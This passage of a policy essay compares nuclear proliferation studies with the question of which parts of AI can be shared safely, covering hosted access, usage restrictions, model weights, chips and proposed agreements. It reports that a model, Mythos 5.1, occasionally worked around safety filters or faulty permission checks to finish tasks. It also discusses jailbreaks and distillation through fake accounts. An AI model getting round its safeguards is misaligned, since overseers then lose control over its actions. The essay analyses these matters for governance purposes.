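| American intelligence | Reporting declined before the 1974 test | A senior informant from 1982 |
| American pressure | No clear threat before the test | Repeated demands from 1976, ending in closure |

In 1977, inspections gave the United States evidence that it could present to Taiwan's leaders. Inspections did not expose the secret plant of the 1980s, which the United States learned about from an informant, Chang. The United States had few informants like him in India, if any.

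Neither kind of evidence would have been enough if Taiwan could have ignored the United States. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites an account of a 1977 meeting at which Taiwanese officials discussed the American demands. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil. Most of the officials thought they had to give in, because nuclear stations would soon generate half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller also argues that American threats to withdraw military support and aid played a key role. India, by contrast, had its own uranium and was not under American protection.

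Differences in timing make the comparison between India and Taiwan an imperfect test of these differences. India built its reactor and separation plant before suppliers worried much about reprocessing. Washington began pressing Taiwan hard two years after India's test, when it knew what such a reactor could do. Taiwan might have got further if it had started ten years earlier.

South Korea gave up sooner. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, including equipment and fuel for South Korea's first nuclear power station. This was shortly after the 1973 oil crisis had shown how much the country needed other sources of energy. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea agreed not to build a reprocessing plant. South Korea dropped the French purchase and, by Miller's account, ended its weapons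 program later in the decade.

In both countries, Washington had leverage because it could cut off civilian nuclear supplies. But both had begun seeking weapons before they started building nuclear power stations, so these cases can't show whether civilian help makes a country want weapons.

### Counting nuclear agreements

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested the link between civilian help and weapons programs using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He argued that countries receiving peaceful help are more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially when they face security threats. Foreign help trains scientists and creates organisations with an interest in nuclear work, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable. South African policymakers, for example, said their weapons program grew out of a "technological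 can-do mentality".

Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), contains an earlier version of the analysis and gives the method and effect sizes in detail. For each country and year, he counted the agreements up to that point that entitled the country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then estimated the chance that a country without a weapons program would start one that year, allowing for wealth, industry, rivals, military disputes, alliances, democracy and trade. Because scholars disagree about when programs began, he ran the analysis with two lists of dates, one by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and one by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke.

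| Change in a country's situation | Increase in yearly chance of starting a program, Singh and Way dates | Same, Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| One more nuclear agreement | 11 per cent | 12 per cent |
| One more military dispute a year | 51 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Reaching a threshold of heavy industry | 325 per cent | 236 per cent |
| Having at least one lasting rival | 868 per cent | 751 per cent |

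The effect of one agreement is small, but a country may sign dozens. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year Singh and Way give for its weapons program. Fuhrmann put the resulting increase at 88 per cent, which is 11 per cent added eight times. But effects multiply in this type of model, so eight more agreements would raise the yearly chance of starting a weapons program by about 130 per cent. With the first set of dates, about 21 extra agreements would have the same effect as one lasting rival.

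The 11 per cent estimate is also uncertain, since Fuhrmann's margin of error runs from almost no effect to about 24 per cent per agreement. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance with the Singh and Way dates but meets it with the other list.

The count also gives an agreement to train a few scientists the same weight as one to supply a large reactor. By 2000 Luxembourg had 63 agreements and India had 39. Neither Pakistan nor Iraq is among the 30 countries with the most agreements. The number of agreements is therefore a rough guide to how much useful help a country received. This does not refute Fuhrmann, whose model compares countries over time and allows for their circumstances.

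### Sensitive help and the dispute of 2010

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, whose work became the book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), studied the most dangerous transfers separately. He counted three kinds of help as sensitive: help designing or building weapons, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries had received such help since 1950. France's help to Israel from 1958 to 1965 is a leading example. Kroenig found that these countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but found no such effect for ordinary civilian help.

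Some of the assistance in Kroenig's category, such as bomb designs, has no civilian use. The plants are harder to classify. The French reprocessing plant for Pakistan had a declared peaceful purpose, but it would have provided one of the hardest parts of a weapons program.

Fuhrmann thought Kroenig's way of measuring ordinary help had led him to miss an effect. Kroenig's measure changed from 0 to 1 in the first year that a country received help in building a reactor, and stayed at 1 however much help followed. Fuhrmann used a running total, which allowed the effect to build up. When he added sensitive help and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to his own model, the effect of each agreement on the likelihood of starting a program fell only from about 11 to 9 per cent. He estimated that countries that had received sensitive help were six to eight times as likely in any year to acquire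 a weapon, but he found no consistent evidence that such help led countries to start programs.

Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticized Fuhrmann's article in the summer 2010 issue of International Security, and Fuhrmann joined the exchange (*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2010). Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's research has very different implications for policy. If Kroenig's results are right, suppliers can sell reactors and train staff fairly safely as long as they withhold enrichment and reprocessing. Fuhrmann rejected that distinction, and the journal's summary of his article states that "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist".

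Fuhrmann's evidence does not fully support so broad a claim. His total combines agreements on training, research reactors and power reactors, so an effect of the total does not prove that each kind of help has an effect. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that countries with nuclear energy agreements were also more likely to seek weapons. But Miller points out that more than twenty countries in the data signed such an agreement and never started building a power reactor.

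*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examines help from the IAEA itself. According to Miller's summary, countries that received the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel, and aid on it is the part of the agency's work closest to bomb material. The finding does not cover the agency's projects in medicine or farming. It fits Kroenig's view that the kind of help matters, but extends the danger to aid that an international agency gives openly.

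### Power stations

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations become more likely to seek weapons, which is a narrower question than Fuhrmann's, and he left out research reactors. He recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it then started a weapons program.

| Situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a program | Starts implied |
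|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20 per cent | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51 per cent | 4 |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25 per cent | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17 per cent | 1 |

(The last column follows from multiplying the two before it. The upper and lower pairs of rows divide the same 15 starts in different ways.)

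The upper pair suggests that a nuclear energy program more than doubles the yearly chance of a weapons program, from 0.20 to 0.51 per cent. The chance is still low, adding up over 30 years to about 6 per cent without an energy program and about 14 per cent with one. Most countries with nuclear power stations never seek weapons, and Miller lists 28 that had not by 2009, including Japan, Sweden and both Germanys.

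The higher rate may also have little to do with the reactors. Countries that can afford nuclear power stations are richer and more industrial than most, which also makes weapons easier to build. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of seeking weapons in a given year were 1.4 times as high in countries with energy programs, a difference that chance could easily explain. For industrial capacity the figure was 7.24. In seven of his nine main models, countries with energy programs were slightly less likely to seek weapons, and none of the nine showed a clear effect in either direction.

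Miller also found that, among countries that sought nuclear weapons, four of the nine with an energy program succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (37.5 per cent). These rates are close, but they depend on how one classifies North Korea, where an American-led consortium briefly worked on a power reactor before the country's first nuclear test. Counting North Korea as having an energy program changes the rates to 50 and about 29 per cent.

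Miller accepts that power stations give countries useful skills and material, but he argues that they also bring political drawbacks that offset these advantages, including attention from foreign intelligence agencies. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons program 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy program and 52 per cent if it did not. But they overestimated it 48 per cent of the time if the country had an energy program and 15 per cent if it did not. They were right 37 per cent of the time with an energy program and 33 per cent without one, so power stations made American analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. Still, a suspicious government is more likely to act, and countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they had an energy program,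 compared with 9 per cent of the years in which they had none.

The declassified papers may not be a fair sample, since governments have more reason to keep their failures secret. Iraq, which had no power reactor, does fit the pattern. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program there and thought an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on getting a large reactor from abroad. Iraq was already working secretly on enrichment by then.

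### Selection, small numbers and uncertain dates

All these studies have the problem that countries do not receive nuclear help at random. A government that wants a bomb has extra reasons to ask for reactors and training. If many such governments receive help, weapons programs will be more common among recipients even if the help makes no difference.

Suppose 20 countries out of 100 want a bomb. Suppliers help 15 of those 20, and 20 of the other 80. Of the countries that want a bomb, 40 per cent start a weapons program whether or not they get help, and none of the other countries start one.

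| | Countries | Weapons programs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 35 | 6 | 17 per cent |
| No help | 65 | 2 | 3 per cent |

Recipients appear more than five times as likely to start a program, even though the help had no effect. Among countries that want a bomb, 40 per cent start a program whether or not they receive help, so comparing only those countries would show that the help made no difference. But researchers can't observe what governments want. They use rivals and military disputes as substitutes, which don't account for ambition, prestige or leaders like Saddam Hussein.

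The bias is probably real, since Fuhrmann himself found that countries seeking weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear help. In a later article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, he concluded that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies. A powerful enemy may therefore lead a country to want a bomb and also lead suppliers to give that country more civilian help.

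Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection in his dissertation. He first predicted how many agreements each country would have from factors such as the price of oil, its nuclear resources, its treaty membership and whether it was a rival of a superpower. He then found that countries with higher predicted numbers were more likely to seek weapons. This test separates cause from effect only if those factors influence weapons programs through civilian help alone. That may be true of the price of oil, but rivalry with a superpower gives a country its own reason to want a bomb, and his measure of nuclear resources includes specialists in explosives. The test makes it less likely that selection explains the whole result, but does not rule that out.

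Every estimate is fragile because there have been so few weapons programs. Singh and Way list 13 countries that started one after 1950, and Fuhrmann's main model used 12 variables to explain when they did. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. One sign of this fragility is the estimated effect of heavy industry on a country's yearly chance of acquiring weapons. Fuhrmann found an increase of 16,200 per cent, while Singh and Way had found 2,340 per cent using nearly the same model without the agreements. Miller's null result has the same weakness. He concedes that with so few cases he could have missed a real effect, though he notes that most of his estimates were small and negative.

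With so few cases, the start date of a single program can change the estimate substantially. If a historian found that one of the six aided programs in the example above began before the help arrived, it would count as an unaided start. The rates would become 5 in 34 and 3 in 66, and the apparent effect of help would fall from more than five times to about three.

In Iraq's case, the answer depends partly on when the weapons program began. Jo and Gartzke date it from 1973, two years before France agreed to sell the Osirak reactor, so the sale could not have prompted it. Singh and Way date it from 1982, after the sale. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that Iraq had no organised program before June 1981 supports the later date. But Saddam had spoken of an Arab bomb in 1975, so even the later date does not prove that the reactor created the ambition to build one.

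Taiwan is on only one of the two lists, Miller's, which ends its program in 1976, twelve years before Taiwan stopped building its secret plutonium plant. Way later revised the list he had made with Singh, and Miller's version also adds Australia, Egypt and Syria, although American intelligence had judged in 1966 that neither Australia nor Egypt was seeking weapons. For Pakistan, Miller's answer to whether a working power reactor came first depends on the eleven months between Bhutto's decision to seek weapons and the start of the KANUPP reactor.

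The end of a program is just as hard to define. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021), a study of how governments get others to give up weapons programs, counts any reduction as a reversal, even if some of the program survives. By that definition, Taiwan had two reversals, in 1977 and 1988. Scholars who require a program to end would count only the second.

A finding can depend on one doubtful case. Before controlling for industry, Miller found a fairly strong link between nuclear energy programs and seeking weapons. The link fell well short of statistical significance when he left out Iran, whose only power reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began.

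### How much of the disagreement remains

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. CIRUS, Osirak and Taiwan's Canadian reactor were research reactors, so none counts as an energy program in Miller's data. Iraq and Israel appear there as countries that sought weapons without an energy program, though France had supplied both with reactors. Miller considers it nearly tautological to ask whether nuclear knowledge in general helps countries build weapons, since a bomb requires such knowledge. His result is good evidence that ordinary power stations are not a strong cause of weapons programs, but it gives governments little reason to think that selling a large research reactor or a reprocessing plant is safe.

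The danger also depends on who receives the help. In Fuhrmann's model, the effects of help and threat multiply. A country with no rival has a 0.05 per cent chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, and ten more agreements raise that to about 0.14 per cent. For a country with a lasting rival, the same ten agreements raise the chance from about 0.48 to about 1.4 per cent. The proportional increase is the same, but the added risk is ten times as large. This would explain why many Western European countries signed dozens of agreements without seeking weapons, while India and Pakistan sought them. However, Taiwan and South Korea also faced serious threats, and neither built a bomb.

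The supplier's leverage seems to be the best explanation for those two, and Miller finds something similar in Sweden. In the late 1940s, Swedish planners designed a civilian program that would also make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, the reactors depended on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper, and these came with inspections. The United States kept fuel prices low partly to encourage such choices. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, and Miller acknowledges that friends and allies of the United States are easy cases for his argument.

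Leverage failed where the supplier did not use it or wanted something else more. Washington never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests came first. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue even if they gave up their weapons, because the sanctions were also a protest against apartheid.

Miller suggests that the fear of nuclear energy may have been a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that expected power stations to lead to weapons inspected them, limited what they sold and threatened to cut off fuel. His result therefore does not mean that these controls were unnecessary. If suppliers relaxed them, the historical rates would be a poor guide to future ones.

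The two scholars nevertheless give suppliers nearly opposite advice. Fuhrmann wants them to reconsider helping other countries with nuclear power. Miller wants the United States to sell more, according to a Dartmouth College summary, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). Russia had come to dominate the market, and the United States cannot threaten to cut off supplies to a country that buys nothing from it. Miller would even stop demanding that customers renounce enrichment and reprocessing, since the demand may send them to other sellers. He would instead oppose enrichment and reprocessing plants through quiet diplomacy and agreements among suppliers.

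Miller's advice is reasonable for power reactors that run on imported fuel, where the evidence of harm is weak and the buyer stays dependent. It is riskier if winning a sale requires leaving open the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology, which both Kroenig and Fuhrmann linked to acquiring weapons. A buyer that can make its own fuel is also much harder to threaten with a fuel cut-off.

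## Which parts of AI can be shared without sharing dangerous capability

Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagreed about whether nuclear suppliers could make their help safe by withholding enrichment and reprocessing. Governments and companies that share AI also have to decide what to withhold. The risk of sharing an item depends largely on what it is and whether someone could use it for dangerous ends without altering it much.

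A developer makes an AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Most customers have only hosted access, meaning they send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

| Shared item | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can see or withdraw | Nearest nuclear route |
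|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | One kind of task | Sees use and can end it, if the supplier runs the application | By-product, if the output helps an attacker |
| Hosted access | Any task that the restrictions allow | Sees requests, within its privacy terms, and can end access at once | By-product, through skills copied from the answers |
| Computing hardware | Train or run any model that the chips can handle | Sees little after delivery, but can refuse the next order | Dual-use purchase, or cover for secret work |
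| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Nothing | No close match; partly like Khan's centrifuge drawings |
| Training of people | Build and adapt models | Nothing | Trained people |

### Finished applications

Single-purpose applications are the closest AI equivalent of the medical tracers that the American consultants of 1946 were willing to leave in national hands. A program trained only to read X-rays can't be made to write a computer virus. But many applications now consist of a general model behind a narrow interface, and their safety depends on what users can get out of the model.

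The American developer Anthropic sells a service called Claude Security, which scans a customer's programs for security flaws and suggests repairs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it runs on Mythos 5.1, a model that Anthropic otherwise opens only to vetted people and organisations. Customers get the scans without direct access to the model, which removes much of the danger. But they still receive a list of flaws, which is as useful to an intruder as to the program's maintainers until someone repairs them. This hardly matters when a firm scans its own private code. It matters more for open-source programs, because anyone can obtain the code and many other organisations run it. The list, like the plutonium from CIRUS, comes from using the item as its maker intended.

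### One model with two levels of protection

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Both are the same model, with identical weights, and differ only in their usage restrictions, which are the refusals, filters and account checks that keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities. In Fable 5.1, automatic filters look for risky requests about biology and computer security and pass them to an older, weaker model to answer.

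In computer security, Anthropic separates finding flaws from exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws. The filters still divert requests to write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in) or to test a system by attacking it.

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of computer-security skill it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. The version for general use will review and repair code but refuses to write demonstration exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Only a small group of testers gets the strongest features at first,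 as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI plans to admit more defenders later through Daybreak, its program for vetted security specialists.

Both companies therefore let the public do part of what an attacker needs. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and has the skill to exploit it can finish the work alone. The restrictions probably hold back unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

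### Restrictions compared with a less capable model

Anthropic has sorted users and their requests rather than separating safe skills from dangerous ones inside the model, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Suppliers that converted research reactors to low-enriched fuel, by contrast, changed the material itself. Usage restrictions are more like posting a guard at a reactor that still holds highly enriched fuel.

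OpenAI's tests of an earlier model suggest why developers rely on the guard. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find unknown flaws and combine exploits. It also trained the new version to refuse fewer risky requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. OpenAI then compared the two on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, into a full exploit. With a limit of 300 turns, the general model did best when run with the permissions OpenAI gives vetted defenders. With 600 turns, the gap narrowed. This is one company's result on one kind of task, but it suggests that the general model already had most of the dangerous skill and that OpenAI only had to relax the restrictions.

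A model that repairs security flaws has to recognise them. Jacobs reported in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 organisations with early access to a Mythos model had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems since April. An attacker with the same access could have searched those systems for the same flaws.

Restrictions can also fail where a missing skill would not, because users look for "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing or arranging requests that get past the restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that outside testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5, the previous version, without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous skills. But its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) conceded that probably no developer can currently resist every jailbreak, and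 that someone will likely find a universal one eventually.

Most of the burden of restrictions falls on honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filters on Fable 5 intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Because attackers are rare, even a low rate of intervention mainly affects other people. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million involve an attacker and that the filters interrupt 2 per cent of all sessions, or 20,000. Even if they catch every attacker, 19,900 of the interruptions affect someone else.

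Many of those people are the defenders whom developers most want to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic has since adjusted its filters, and users of its programming tool can expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, with 55.8 per cent against 60.9. Since their weights are identical, most of the difference presumably comes from tasks that the filters passed to a weaker model.

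The restrictions withhold more in biology. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in making many medicines. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. Fable 5.1 passes questions about life-science research to weaker models, so scientists need vetted access to use this ability. When Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic had opened it only to a set of American organisations, though it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners. For the time being, other countries could share the model's general benefits but not its most valuable medical uses.

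### What a host can see and take back

A company that hosts a model can see far more of what its customers do than any reactor supplier could, except perhaps France while its technicians worked at Osirak. Anthropic at first required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days to study new attacks. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Anthropic also made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing one, without telling them.

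The host can also withdraw the model within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not easily sort customers by nationality. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. Customers could not keep running the models during the shutdown because they had no copies, whereas Pakistan kept the KANUPP reactor after Canada withdrew and learned to make fuel for it.

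However, the host's view of what customers do is already narrowing. Many businesses do not want a supplier to hold their data, and Anthropic is introducing a system that stores it on computers the customer controls. By default, the customer, not Anthropic, will do any human review. Anthropic expects to keep detecting misuse automatically, but its staff will see less of what happened.

Customers can also copy some of a model's skill by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it takes large numbers of requests, often sent through thousands of fake accounts. Whoever makes the second model decides whether it has any restrictions. Fable 5 sent suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model, and Fable 5.1 blocks new accounts from using one well-known technique. These measures make copying harder, but a host cannot rule it out, because distillation uses the same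 answers that customers pay for.

Unlike a reactor, an AI model can work around its own safeguards, so a host must monitor the model as well as the customers. In rare cases, under 0.01 per cent of the outputs checked, Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task.

### Computing hardware

Advanced chips do not meet the first condition, because the same chips can train a model for medical use or one for hacking hospitals. Similarly, the inverters that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges were also used in ordinary industry. A large civilian data centre would also give a government a respectable reason to own thousands of chips, and some of them could run secret work. Tuwaitha gave Iraq a similar reason to employ nuclear scientists.

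Once the chips have left, the supplier can see little of how they are used. It can threaten to send no more, which gives it leverage because few companies can make them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But the article also cites reports that smugglers have taken advanced chips to China on a large scale, and predicts that Chinese firms will eventually catch up. A supplier can keep more control by renting out chips in its own data centres, where it can cut off a customer's access.

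The number of chips matters, as the power of a research reactor did. A country with few chips cannot train a leading model in any useful time. But running a model that someone else has trained takes far fewer chips than training one, so a limit on chips protects much less once the weights of a powerful model are public.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a 2024 study of controls on computing power in which Sastry and colleagues raised this problem. They favour controlling chips because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical goods made by a few companies. But they caution that chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing trained weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel, could undermine the controls.

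### Model weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and recipients gain most from this kind of sharing. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their language or industry, and keep it whatever the developer or its government later decides. A school or clinic without an internet connection cannot use a hosted model, but it could still run a small open-weight model on a local computer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that two billion people have no internet access.

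A supplier that releases a model's weights gives up the control it had as a host. It cannot see what people do with the model or recall the copies, and people can remove the model's restrictions, leaving only the limits of its ability. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.1, it would therefore in effect be publishing Mythos 5.1 too.

If a model's weights are released, the model itself therefore has to be useful without having the dangerous capability. Pakistan's PARR-1 reactor was fairly safe to supply in this sense because its fuel produced hardly any plutonium. Small or specialised models can meet the same standard. It is much harder to see how a first-rate general programming model could, because repairing code and attacking it are so closely related.

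Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by months. A developer that withholds its weights therefore delays the spread of a dangerous skill but does not prevent it, unless the makers of open-weight models also hold back. Delay is more useful here than it was in the nuclear cases. If Canada had delayed India's plutonium by five years, the eventual Indian bomb would have been just as destructive. With AI, by contrast, defenders can use a few months' lead to repair software flaws, leaving fewer for later attackers. This works only if they repair flaws as fast as they find them, and someone still had to fix the 10,000 that early users of Mythos reported.

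### Training of people

Engineers who learn to build AI models abroad keep that ability when they go home, and their teachers can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Pakistan's trained staff still needed centrifuges and uranium to build nuclear weapons. AI engineers need chips and a model to start from, but they can download the model.

Few people propose to restrict such training. AI Frontiers points out that having more physics doctorates makes it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons. Secrecy offers little protection. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that even comparable security would not stop key AI ideas from leaking to rivals.

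Hosted models may also replace some human teaching. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An AI company that offers a model to the public does not select its users the way a nuclear supplier selected the foreign scientists it admitted to its laboratories, so it has to limit what the model will teach.

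### Whether the differences defeat the comparison

Critics of the comparison between nuclear technology and AI have a strong argument, because software can be copied almost for free. Even with Khan's drawings, Pakistan had to buy and assemble thousands of parts, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

AI also has no physical quantity that marks a weapon's worth, like the 8 kg of plutonium that IAEA inspectors can plan their visits around. OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, so testers have to judge a model by its performance, which depends on the tools and time they allow. On ExploitBench, doubling the number of turns changed the gap between two models. AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old one transforms the country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees.

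The benefits of AI are also much broader than those of nuclear power. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in nearly every industry, so those who are refused AI lose more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their example is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and children died in difficult births. Forceps had no military use, so the example does not settle what to do with a model that can also break into computers. Their argument also does not require developers to publish weights. They expect a mixture of methods, including released models, free access and services that governments provide.

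Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, conclude from such differences that controls like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They argue that nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is general-purpose software that is difficult or impossible to contain. AI Frontiers similarly argues that suppliers can control access only if they hold something nobody can do without, and that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.

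Afina and Lewis are right that nobody can account for software as inspectors account for plutonium, but they exaggerate how scarce the nuclear materials were. Plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured goods. India and Pakistan both had natural uranium, but at first they lacked the plants to process it and the knowledge to build them. Chips are scarce for much the same reason, since few factories can make them. Afina and Lewis also wrote, in 2023, that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. The developers' assessments in 2026 make it harder to treat the dangerous skills as hypothetical, although they do not prove that a catastrophe is likely and they come from the companies that sell the models.

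Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. This answers another objection, that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. India's "peaceful" explosion was one such crisis. The American order of June 2026 led to a similar dispute. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and by its account the method consisted of asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, as defenders do every day. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported instead that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the restricted model. Less than three months later, Anthropic was letting every user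 of Fable 5.1 search for flaws.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use nuclear failures as warnings, or cite old proposals for international control as evidence that governments can consider radical ideas. She argues that it is also useful to learn when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

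An AI developer can share many of a model's benefits through hosted access and still keep the model. This gives it a means of control that Canada lacked when it gave India a research reactor. Canada had to build the reactor at Trombay, and it had little say in what happened there afterwards. A developer that releases the model's weights gives up this means of control.

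## What agreements and inspection can secure when AI is shared

A supplier that hosts a model can monitor its customers and cut them off, but one that hands over chips or weights has to rely on the recipient's promise, on noticing a breach in time, and on someone being willing to respond. Several proposed agreements would make access to AI depend on restraint, and most of them borrow from Atoms for Peace.

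### Proposals that trade access for restraint

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI, according to AI Frontiers. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* (Law and Ho, 2023) discussed what AI policy could learn from the agency's mandate to both promote and control nuclear technology. The two tasks can conflict. Law and Ho cite research by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow that linked civilian nuclear assistance to weapons programs.

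O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members, which could choose between subsidised use of models, help in adapting them, computing capacity, training and cash. Members would also keep high-risk models and the chips needed to make them from non-member states. O'Keefe recognised that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights. He wanted benefits that would strengthen recipients without rewarding defection, but left their design open.

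*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes AI counterparts to the two main nuclear institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large numbers of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. Belfield thinks the threat of a cut-off would work because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so India could keep the plutonium CIRUS had made.

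Other plans change who supplies AI or who does the checking. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly, much as Eisenhower's uranium bank would have distributed nuclear material. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and colleagues to certify whole countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

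*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things the leading countries and companies could share: the resources for making AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. Money is the safest of these, because it gives the recipient no AI capability directly, though it could buy some. Sharing the technology can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which help narrows the gap between two rivals and tempts the weaker one into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

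| Proposal | What recipients get | What they promise | What others check | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Use of models, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety rules at home, and no spread of high-risk AI to non-members | Inspections, reviews by other members, national intelligence | Expulsion and loss of hardware and software |
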